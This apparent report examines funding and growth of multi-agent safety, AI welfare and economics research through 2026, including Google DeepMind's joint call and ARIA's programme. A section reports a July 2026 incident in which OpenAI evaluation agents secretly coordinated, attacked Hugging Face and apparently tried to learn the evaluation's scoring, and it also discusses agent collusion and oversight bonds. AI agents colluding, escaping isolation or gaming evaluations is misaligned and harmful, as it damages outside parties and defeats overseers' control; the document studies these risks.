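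### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. At least two members of its economic research team had left, including Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* and left in September. In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company.

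OpenAI's spokesman answered that the team did rigorous work that helped the public see the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause. He said the company had expanded this work since appointing its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. After Cunningham's departure, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he added that because the company also puts AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as publish research on problems.

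The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kwon did not deny that the company weighed the consequences of publishing, and a company can support careful research while being slower to release the parts that hurt it. OpenAI did publish GDPval, in which a rival's model won, but that result is less embarrassing than evidence that its product is putting people out of work. Cunningham's message is stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts because it came from someone who had done the research. But without the unpublished papers, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI suppressed a sound result or rejected a weak one. Cunningham later joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

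### Why the companies moved

Users' attachment to chatbots is the best-documented cause of OpenAI's research on emotional use. Jang said that more and more people were telling the company that ChatGPT felt like "someone", and that this made questions about consciousness urgent sooner than expected. Lawsuits over harm to teenagers gave companies another reason to study emotional conversations with chatbots.

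Concern about jobs probably drove much of the economic research. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Politicians wanted to know what companies proposed to do. OpenAI (2026) listed the workforce and economic transition among its policy priorities in June of that year. Companies benefit from having their own figures in this debate, so critics worry about which figures they choose to release.

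The welfare programme depended more on particular people. When Anthropic hired Fish, who had helped to start Eleos, it gained both a researcher and much of an outside research agenda. One would not have predicted this from commercial incentives alone. But Anthropic now has a practical reason to continue, because it has observed internal states in recent models that resemble negative emotion and contribute to misbehaviour. If a model in good psychological condition is also safer, welfare research helps the product, and developers have less incentive to neglect it than they seemed to have in 2024.

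### Ways in for outside researchers

Some companies give outside researchers money or data. Anthropic publishes the totals behind its Economic Index, but not the conversations. In June 2025 it began offering grants of up to $50,000 for research on AI's economic effects, and in December OpenAI offered up to $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health.

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to do safety research with the company's staff. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), by two fellows and an Anthropic researcher, compared five companies' models for signs that they consider one another's welfare. It found the most signs in Claude Opus 4.8, which was the most likely to support an agent that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also favoured models of their own family. Such concern could make agents more cooperative,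 but it could also lead misaligned agents to help each other. Because an Anthropic model ranked highest, the study is a good candidate for replication by people with no tie to Anthropic, who can use the code the team released.

OpenAI went further in November 2026 by admitting assessors from four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The scheme covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but not welfare or economics. Including a few economists would most directly answer the complaints of 2025, if the company agreed to the questions in advance and could remove private data but not conclusions it disliked.

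Until then, outside researchers add little by producing another general count of what people ask chatbots, because the companies can do this faster and with better data. It would be more useful to check the existing counts. Independent researchers could classify a sample of the same conversations and see whether the share of emotional or automated use depends on the classifier's instructions. They could also apply one set of categories to several companies' data, so that a difference between Claude and ChatGPT reflected their users rather than different definitions.

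Outside research matters most when the findings would be unwelcome to the company. Researchers can study some of AI's effects on pay and hiring through government statistics and employers' records, which the labs don't control. To study harm to chatbot users, they can ask people to donate their chat histories, as Jared Moore's team did. This method can show that a harm exists, though not how common it is, and it gives researchers a specific question to ask the company that holds the rest of the data.

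## June 2026: a joint 10 million dollar call for multi-agent safety

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind announced a joint call for proposals to help fund outside research on multi-agent safety, with up to $10 million available. Its partners were the Cooperative AI Foundation, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also supported the call. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, built their own teams to study welfare and the economy.

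### The terms

Researchers anywhere in the world could apply for up to $300,000, or for $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious projects. Projects could last one or two years. The $10 million would pay for ten of the largest grants or 33 grants of $300,000. Schmidt Sciences, which runs the application process, let companies join projects but not lead them. Independent researchers could apply if a nonprofit managed the money for them.

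Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to make decisions in autumn 2026. By early December they did not seem to have named any recipients. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), a weekend contest in November with $4,000 in prizes, had already used the call's four research headings as its tracks.

The funders wanted research on agents that act for different principals in realistic conditions. They ruled out simple games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma unless applicants had a credible way to extend the results to agents with tools and lasting memories. Most earlier experiments that mixed rival companies' models would have needed a more realistic setting to qualify.

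### General intelligence from narrower agents

The funders said three papers inspired the call: the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 paper on multi-agent risks, a Google DeepMind paper and the plan for an ARIA programme.

Most safety methods assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will arrive as one system from one developer. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argued that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that pass work to one another. In the paper's example, a group of agents can produce a financial report even if no member could do so alone. One agent searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse trends, and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results.

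A single agent with search and coding tools can now write such a report, so the economic argument matters more than the example. The best general model costs too much for most tasks, and businesses will often choose a cheaper specialist that is good enough. If so, general ability could build up in the network that connects the specialists. If the best models improve faster than these networks, one model may reach general ability first. Tomašev and colleagues think their safeguards would be useful in either case, since several general systems would also have to interact with one another.

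A patchwork might have no clear moment of arrival, because nobody releases a network the way a developer releases a single model. This leaves no obvious point at which to test it, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking which tasks groups of agents can routinely do that no member can do alone.

Their main proposal is to let agents trade inside a controlled market with rules that make harmful behaviour expensive:

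- **Identity.** Every agent would have an ID linked to its legal owner.
- **Charges.** An agent that filled a shared database with near-copies of existing text would pay a high fee, because the clutter makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate.
- **Circuit breakers.** The market would slow down or pause when activity became dangerously unstable, as stock exchanges do.
- **Bonds.** An agent would deposit money before taking on a risky task and lose it if an independent overseer found malice or negligence.

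These rules depend on one another, since the bond must be larger when the overseer catches less cheating. Suppose cheating would earn an agent's owner $500, which the owner keeps even if the overseer catches the agent. If the overseer catches one cheat in four, the owner expects to lose a quarter of the bond, so the bond must exceed $2,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If the overseer catches nine in ten, about $560 is enough. Small firms may be unable to afford the large bonds that weak oversight requires.

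The market also needs a boundary. An earlier Google DeepMind paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), explains that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents' money has to connect with the real economy. But every connection could let a crisis among the agents spread to people. Tomašev and colleagues propose that people approve actions that affect the outside world, but acknowledge that there could be too many to check. They also warn that whoever runs the market's central systems could abuse them. Many of the measures do not yet exist in usable form.

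### ARIA's agreements between agents

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) starts from the time and money people need to find a partner, negotiate a deal and enforce it. Because of these demands, many small agreements never happen, such as one over two pence worth of pollution. AI agents could make these deals. For example, a delivery van's agent could pay residents' agents a small fee to drive down their street, in place of a rule that either bans all vehicles or allows them all.

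ARIA uses "contract" broadly, to include a security procedure that both sides follow. In another example, a lender reads someone's financial history and then proves cryptographically that it has deleted the data. If agents could make such agreements directly, they would not have to route every deal through one company's platform. Reliable commitments would also help with the bargaining problems in Clifton's 2020 agenda.

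However, ARIA acknowledges that teaching agents cryptography could also help them, or malicious people, to collude against everyone else.

The programme's budget is £49.8 million, several times that of the joint call. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), it pays for open-source tools, fundamental research and the Arena, a competition with an initial prize pool of £8 million. Teams will score points for completing tasks and obeying security rules while other agents try to make them fail. ARIA plans a physical site in Britain where agents will run small organisations that trade, operate machines and sell real products. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), ARIA offered up to £10 million to design and build the Arena.

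Unlike the joint call, Scaling Trust has named its first recipients. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams building tools and describes two working on theory. One of the tool-building teams, at Cambridge, is embedding watermarks in robots' movements so that others can verify how the robots behave. Another is Samuele Marro's. Marro had already studied whether agents can design, negotiate and follow their own rules for a deal. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* compares these rules to the contracts that companies sign when they don't trust each other. ARIA had hoped to start with at least seven theory teams, including three research centres, and now accepts further applications every quarter.

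Not all of the £49.8 million counts as safety funding. ARIA told applicants that Scaling Trust "is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals too focused on safety would be at a disadvantage. It also called a path to commercial viability extremely important. The joint call, by contrast, excludes work that mainly develops a commercial product or improves what agents can do.

### Four kinds of research

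Schmidt Sciences puts test environments first, because researchers can't compare safeguards without a realistic place to try them. Realistic environments are expensive to run. If 10,000 agents each make 100 model calls a day for 30 days, at 5,000 tokens per call, one run uses 150 billion tokens. That costs $150,000 at $1 per million tokens and $750,000 at $5. One question is therefore whether small, cheap models can stand in for the leading ones. To find out, a team could run the same modest-sized market with each kind of model and report which results match. If the small models reproduced prices well but not fraud, researchers could use them to study only prices.

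The second kind of research, on the science of agent networks, studies how a group's behaviour follows from its members and the connections between them. The funders are particularly interested in sudden changes as a population grows or becomes more connected. Suppose each agent deals with eight others and passes a false claim to each with a probability of 10 per cent. One affected agent then misleads 0.8 others on average, and the claim dies out after reaching about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents. With 12 contacts the figure is 1.2, so each round of spreading tends to be larger than the last and the claim can reach much of the network. Real agents check claims and change their behaviour, so the threshold between these outcomes is harder to find. Researchers would have a good answer if they could estimate it from small groups and then correctly predict what happens in a larger, untested group.

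Agent infrastructure includes the systems that agents use to identify themselves, communicate and make commitments. Companies are rapidly adopting shared standards such as Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025. Schmidt Sciences thinks these standards tend to be designed for usefulness first and security second, but that replacing them would be difficult once everyone depends on them. It therefore wants researchers to test and strengthen the existing ones. One problem is how to give an agent a reputation when its owner can copy it, or delete it and start again under a new name. A good solution would specify which copies inherit a bad record, keep fraud unprofitable even for someone with thousands of copies, and give honest newcomers a chance. Even accurate records might not be enough, since the models in CoopEval made poor use of them.

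The last kind of research is oversight of whole populations of agents. No single company sees everything that happens when agents from many companies interact, and methods for supervising one agent may not work for thousands. For example, if a chain of agents from five companies causes a loss, it may be hard to tell who was responsible. To test a tool that traces the cause, researchers could run it on simulated accidents whose causes they already know. A good tool would usually identify the cause from the partial records that companies are willing to share, and would rarely identify the wrong party.

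### What companies would pay for anyway

The funders expect market forces to solve some of these problems and leave others unsolved. They did not say which, but their reviewers were to consider whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives made a commercial solution unlikely.

Tomašev and colleagues describe one such failure. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive to run. If the checks raise the price of a task from 10 cents to 12 and buyers can't tell which agents have them, most customers will choose the cheaper service, and careful companies will lose business. Certificates could solve this if customers trusted them and were willing to pay the extra two cents.

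The incentive argument suggests the following division of the call's topics.

| Topic | Would companies pay? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proving who an agent is and what it may spend | Mostly | A shop needs to know that a payment is genuine |
| Checking that the other side kept a deal | Mostly | A broken deal costs the customer directly |
| Stopping attacks that spread between agents | Partly | A company protects its own agents but gains less from protecting others |
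| Reputation records | Partly | A marketplace wants records of its own sellers, but not ones they can take to a rival |
| Realistic test environments | Partly | Companies build them for their own products, but public ones also help competitors |
| Tracing harm across several companies | Little | The company at fault may prefer not to know |
| Detecting collusion on prices | Little | Sellers gain from it and customers pay |
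| Predicting sudden changes in a whole population | Little | The benefit is spread over everyone |
| Defining when a group acts as one agent | Little | Anyone can use the theory once it is public |

The middle group is the hardest for a funder to judge. Microsoft paid for Magentic Marketplace and published its results, so companies sometimes share test environments. A grant in this group adds the most if it pays for something companies would not share, such as a test of several companies' products under the same conditions.

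Laws and insurance can change these incentives. A law that made sellers compensate customers for collusion by their pricing agents would give sellers a reason to pay for detecting it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that insurers could charge more to cover agents without adequate safeguards.

It also matters who owns the agents. In July, a month after the call opened, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Apart Research. OpenAI ran them all and was blamed, so it has strong reasons to prevent another such attack. The joint call leaves out solutions that need one overseer controlling every agent, which would not work when the agents belong to different companies.

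### A developer as co-funder

In 2024 Delaney and colleagues found no multi-agent safety papers from the three leading labs. Google DeepMind has since published several relevant papers, including *Distributional AGI Safety*, which would probably have met their criteria. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says the company spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe, and now sees a need for research on how they interact. It also mentions the company's recent work on "AI Agent Traps", which studies how agents can fail in hostile surroundings.

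Delaney and colleagues had expected such a shift, and it does not refute the incentive argument. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and is worth $3 million to Google and $30 million to everyone else. Google would not pay for it alone, but would gain by contributing up to $3 million if others paid the rest. The funders do not seem to have published their individual shares, so outsiders cannot tell how much Google was willing to pay.

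Google had helped fund outside safety research before. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million, set up in late 2023 with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences. The new call differs because a frontier developer chose multi-agent safety as its subject.

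The money makes the area easier for outside researchers to enter but also less neglected. At $200,000 per researcher per year, $10 million would support 25 people for two years. If they joined a field of ten, the next newcomer would increase the total effort by 2.9 per cent instead of 10 per cent. That newcomer might still achieve more than before if the grants produced good shared test environments.

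Google's involvement could also influence which questions get funded. The call excludes research on unequal access to agents and the concentration of power, as well as purely legal and policy research. Yet Tomašev and colleagues recommend preventing any group from gaining too much computing power or influence in an agent market, and they regard regulation as an essential layer of defence. Schmidt Sciences says that the call is technical and that power concentration is a separate agenda. That explanation is reasonable, and there is no evidence that Google asked for either exclusion. But researchers who want to study whether a few companies will control the agent economy need another funder, preferably one without a stake in the findings.

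Funding also does not give researchers access to data. The funders asked for ways to use records from real deployments to build test environments and check their accuracy, but offered applicants no such records. Google could supply some from its own products, with private details removed.

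## Did the areas grow, and was guidance the cause?

Multi-agent safety attracted more money and more applicants in 2026 than in 2020, and researchers almost certainly published more papers on it. It is much less clear whether the field grew faster than AI research as a whole, or whether it would have grown without guidance once companies began selling agents. Nobody seems to have published a year-by-year count of the field's papers, workshops or researchers.

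### Two incomplete counts

The largest count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of whether AI safety researchers examine harm to Black communities. It found no safety paper whose abstract mentioned these communities. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, held between 2020 and 2025, by subject. The models classed 2,182 as safety research. Only 19 of those were mainly about multi-agent safety, compared with 761 on interpretability.

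Silva did not break the 19 papers down by year. But the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, so even if all 19 had appeared in 2025, they would have made up only 1.5 per cent of that year's total. Multi-agent safety has not become a large subject at the main conferences.

It may still have grown quickly outside Silva's count. The count includes only two papers on control, although by 2026 OpenAI was using control safeguards on its own coding agents, and it could have missed most of the work in other young fields too. Silva left out workshops and the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where new subjects often appear first. The definition of safety was also narrow, so a game-theory paper on cooperation could have been classed as general machine learning.

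*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research, includes preprints and forum posts. Its *Multi-agent first* page lists 62 pieces of work from the year to November 2025, in six research agendas. Only 24 of them, in two agendas, are about making several AI systems safe together. The rest deal with questions such as whose values an AI should follow. The survey lists 22 pieces of work on control, another young field, so by this measure multi-agent safety and control were about the same size. It lists 44 on sparse coding, a single interpretability technique.

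The multi-agent section was new in 2025, but it may not reflect growth, because Arb Research rearranged much of the survey that year. According to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, the survey's links rose from about 300 to about 800 partly because the reviewers looked harder. They estimated that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year. At that rate 300 links would have become 360, and the wider search would account for the other 440. The entries also need checking, since one commenter found three papers from their own organisation listed under titles that did not exist.

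### More papers of every kind

Paper counts have also become a worse measure of research effort, because AI tools make papers quicker to write. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. A field whose monthly arXiv submissions doubled over those two years therefore only kept its share of the total.

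An area has to grow faster to keep pace with AI research than with arXiv as a whole. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the same period, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the server's new limits on submissions. If multi-agent safety had grown from 20 papers a month to 60, its share of all arXiv papers would have risen, but its share of the AI category would have fallen by about half.

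Some of the competing papers have little value. Gault (2026) reported that moderators were seeing more single studies split into several papers, and more dense papers written by AI. A field with careful researchers could therefore lose share without losing much influence. The limit of two submissions a month, which began on 1 October, did not immediately reverse the trend. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported about 42,000 submissions in October.

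Safety papers at the ten conferences in Silva's study provide another baseline: they rose from 580 in 2024 to 1,282 in 2025. Multi-agent safety papers would have had to more than double in that year to keep their share of safety research. No published figure shows whether they did.

Funding figures are harder to inflate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's seven grants that began between 2021 and 2023 totaled roughly $1.6 million, while the joint call of June 2026 alone offered up to $10 million. Applications for the foundation's PhD fellowship rose by about a third in its second year. Funding and interest have therefore almost certainly grown, but nobody has shown that multi-agent safety takes up a larger share of AI research than it did in 2024.

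### Dates of the calls and the products

The two main explanations for the growth are guidance and agent products. If guidance drove it, new work should follow the agendas and funding calls, cite them, use their funders' money and include subjects that no customer would pay for. If agent products drove it, the work should follow product launches, concentrate on security and reliability, and come largely from companies. Delaney and colleagues predicted in 2024 that companies would find multi-agent safety more useful as they deployed more agents.

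| Date | Guidance and its funding | Agent products and protocols |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Three research agendas and Critch's ratings | |
| May 2021 | Cooperative AI Foundation, with $15 million committed | |
| March 2024 | | Devin, a coding agent, enters private testing |
| October 2024 | | Anthropic releases a test version of Claude that can operate a computer |
| November 2024 | | Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data |
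| January 2025 | | OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites |
| February 2025 | The foundation's report on multi-agent risks | |
| April 2025 | | Google's Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents |
| September 2025 | | Standards for purchases by agents, one from Google and one from OpenAI and Stripe |
| June 2026 | Joint call for multi-agent safety | |

Agents also became much more capable. *AI in 2025*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that when the agent Devin appeared, it solved about 14 per cent of the tasks in a test of repairing real software. By November 2025 the best models solved 74 per cent.

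Guidance alone did not create a large field from 2020 to 2023. Those years come closest to a natural experiment, since the guidance existed but companies sold hardly any AI agents. Very little happened beyond the foundation's first grants, and the 2024 count of lab papers included none mainly about multi-agent safety.

That counts against guidance being enough on its own, but it may still have been necessary. The foundation had spent little of its money, and the language models of the time were bad at negotiating and worse at shopping, so there was less to study. Some of the researchers who later did the work were still in training.

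From 2025, dates no longer show whether guidance or products prompted a paper. The report on multi-agent risks came out a month after Operator and two months before Agent2Agent, so a paper from late 2025 could be a response to any of them. Products also prompted some of the guidance. Schmidt Sciences opened the joint call by observing that people increasingly deploy agents in settings with other agents. A researcher who answers that call is following guidance, but the call might not have existed without the products.

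### Who wrote the papers and who paid

Six papers from 2025 and 2026 give a rough test of the predictions about authors and money.

| Paper | Who carried it out | Known money from the funders of the guidance | Commercial demand for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) | Microsoft | No | Fairly strong |
| *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) | Google DeepMind | No | Mixed |
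| *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) | Academics | No | Weak |
| *CoopEval* (2026) | Mainly academics in Pittsburgh and Toronto | Yes, from the Cooperative AI Foundation | Mixed |
| *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) | Mainly students in Ho Chi Minh City | No | Weak |
| *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) | Two Anthropic fellows and an Anthropic researcher | No | Weak |

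Neither explanation fits the six papers well. Only *CoopEval* has a known financial tie to the guidance, and only *Magentic Marketplace* looks like work expected from a company preparing to sell agents. Six papers are far too few for percentages, and these are well documented rather than typical. A paper with no known tie to a funder may also have an undisclosed one.

The two studies by academics and students suggest that both explanations leave out how affordable AI models had become. By 2026 anyone with a few hundred dollars could run five companies' models against one another. Commercial competition had made the models good and cheap, and researchers then used them to study questions with no commercial value. Research on a subject that no customer would pay for is therefore weaker evidence of guidance than it first seems.

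Citations suggest that guidance played a larger role. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) draws on the seven risk factors in the foundation's report. *What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?* (2025) studies practical problems that programmers report on the websites Stack Overflow and GitHub. For part of the framework it uses to describe them, it cites a research agenda on multi-agent security led by Christian Schroeder de Witt, whose Oxford post the foundation had helped to pay for.

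The joint call cites Critch and Krueger, Clifton's agenda and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, all from 2020. These citations clearly connect early guidance to later funding, but they don't show that the call would have been different without that guidance. The call also cites Marvin Minsky's work from 1986 and several other studies from before 2020, so researchers were thinking about societies of artificial agents long before anyone called the subject neglected.

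### What the papers are about

If products were the main cause, much of the new research should concern agents that break down, leak information or pass faults to one another, and a good deal of it does. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of 683 papers on agents that change as they work, groups multi-agent studies by how problems spread, how agents hand over tasks and how they use shared files. Any company running a team of agents would want to know about all three.

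Schmidt Sciences notes that most present-day multi-agent systems consist of agents directed by a single person or organisation. Commercial demand is therefore strongest for research on these systems, and much weaker for research on agents that act for different people or organisations, the kind the Cooperative AI Foundation most wanted. A count that combines the two kinds of research could show rapid growth even if the second had barely grown.

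The methods used in multi-agent research fit less well with the explanation that products drove its growth. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) reviews 262 papers on how to validate AI agents, 47 of them mainly about multi-agent systems. Those 47 relied mostly on benchmarks. Few monitored agents while they ran, and none used an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company running thousands of agents needs monitoring at least as much as another benchmark. Companies may have built monitoring tools and kept them private, in which case published papers understate how much work products have prompted.

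The choice of survey also affects the answer, whatever is true of the field as a whole. Arb Research looks for work by people who describe themselves as concerned with alignment or safety, who are more likely to have read the agendas, so surveys like this will tend to make guidance look important. Reviews of agent engineering start from systems that people are building, so they will tend to make products look important.

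### The July 2026 incident

A third possible cause is a safety incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, describes a large cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran in July 2026. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation scored them.

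The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. Hammond and colleagues had called this kind of collective behaviour speculative 17 months earlier and knew of no case among advanced agents. The incident is the best evidence so far that the danger described in the guidance is real.

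The incident involved only OpenAI's own agents, so it did not test what happens when agents from rival companies meet, which is the part of the field that most needs outside researchers.

METR and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated within weeks. In September, outside researchers reported in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on collusion.wiki, that a separate group of agents, apparently also OpenAI's, had left about 18,000 posts on a small public website. By October, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* had cited company accounts of the Hugging Face attack, but only as background.

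The joint funding call came out a month before the attack, so the attack cannot have caused it, and no grant programme seems to have started in response since. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run AI models during its investigation, more than the joint call's ordinary maximum of $300,000 for an entire project. Few outside groups could afford a similar investigation without help from the company they were investigating.

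METR itself mainly asked for access, which a grant can't provide. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve, which strengthens the case for studying why agents behave this way.

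The incident cannot explain any growth before July 2026, and most conference papers it inspires will not appear until 2027. It will probably increase work on monitoring large teams of agents, because the labs now urgently need it. Its effect on research into agents with different owners may depend on whether funders treat the two as one subject.

### Areas with less commercial demand

AI welfare is a better test than multi-agent safety of whether guidance caused growth, because hardly any customers were asking for it. The field showed signs of growth in 2026, such as Longview's second funding round and new experiments on models' preferences. Silva's 2,182 safety papers include only one on AI welfare, and Arb Research leaves AI rights out of its survey. But conference papers are an incomplete measure of the field, because philosophers mostly publish elsewhere.

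Guidance probably played a larger role in AI welfare, since the usual commercial reasons were missing. Anthropic now does much of what *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* asked of companies. But it had supported that paper and hired one of its authors, so its interest was not simply a response to outside advice. We can be fairly confident that a small group of people made a difference, but much less confident that they did so by publishing their advice.

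Some research useful to AI welfare came from safety researchers with other motives. Arb Research lists 14 pieces of work on models' values and preferences, and describes this work mainly as a way to find and control dangerous values and preferences, such as a preference for AI systems over people. Welfare funding therefore deserves less credit, but the field is larger than a search for the word "welfare" would suggest.

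There seems to be no count of papers or researchers for AI tools that help people reason. Forecasting, which had prizes and paying customers, advanced rapidly even though Coefficient Giving closed its forecasting fund. By contrast, tools for tracing claims and adding context had detailed guidance and many small grants but a weaker market, and they have produced more prototypes than widely used products. This is consistent with the idea that guidance can start projects but rarely makes them large.

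There is no separate count of systemic safety papers either. The nearest substitute is AI ethics, which Silva found made up roughly 5 to 7 per cent of conference papers throughout the period, while safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, mostly because the conferences grew. AI ethics is a poor match for systemic safety, since fairness and privacy make up almost two thirds of it. Misinformation and public discourse, which is a closer match, had 187 papers in six years.

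Silva found that about 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated measurements, while only 1.1 per cent used data from participants and 0.8 per cent used evidence from deployed systems. Weidinger and colleagues had asked for more evidence of the last two kinds in 2023. British and Canadian grants paid for some, but a few dozen short projects could hardly change the methods of a field that published more than a thousand conference papers in 2025.

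### Topics more than volume

Agent products and the cheap models behind them probably account for most of the growth in multi-agent papers. The slow growth before 2024 supports this explanation, as does the contrast between forecasting and the less commercial reasoning tools. This evidence is indirect, so it justifies only moderate confidence, and a proper count of papers by year and subject could show that the explanation is wrong.

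There is better evidence that guidance changed what some researchers worked on. The Cooperative AI Foundation steered its money away from commercially valuable work, and its PhD fellowships mostly went to people who were already doctoral students. Such a programme adds few researchers, but it can draw existing ones towards a subject they might otherwise have left. They may then do less of something else, perhaps in another neglected area.

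Guidance also influenced institutions. Through the joint call, Google DeepMind is now helping to fund research on problems that outsiders helped to define. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) comes with a companion report on managing the risks of agents, and one of its ten principles is "multi-agent stability". The main document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, cites the agenda on multi-agent security. Officials might have taken up the subject anyway, but without the earlier work they would have had to sort out the problems for themselves.

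Researchers could test whether guidance affected the choice of topics by comparing growth in the subjects that the foundation favoured in 2025 with growth in those it declined. Better agents made it easier to study both conflict between agents with different goals and coordination failures between agents with the same goal. If the number of papers on conflict grew much faster, guidance would be a plausible reason, but more capable models may also have made simple coordination failures rarer and less interesting.

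The joint call's funders could test this more directly by tracking applicants they narrowly reject, as the foundation could for its PhD fellowship. Suppose there are 20 such teams. If 15 carry out much the same project with other money, the call will have added fewer projects than its budget suggests. If 15 stay in AI research but turn to the reliability of coding agents, the call will have changed what researchers study. It will have increased the amount of research only to the extent that such teams would have done no research without a grant.
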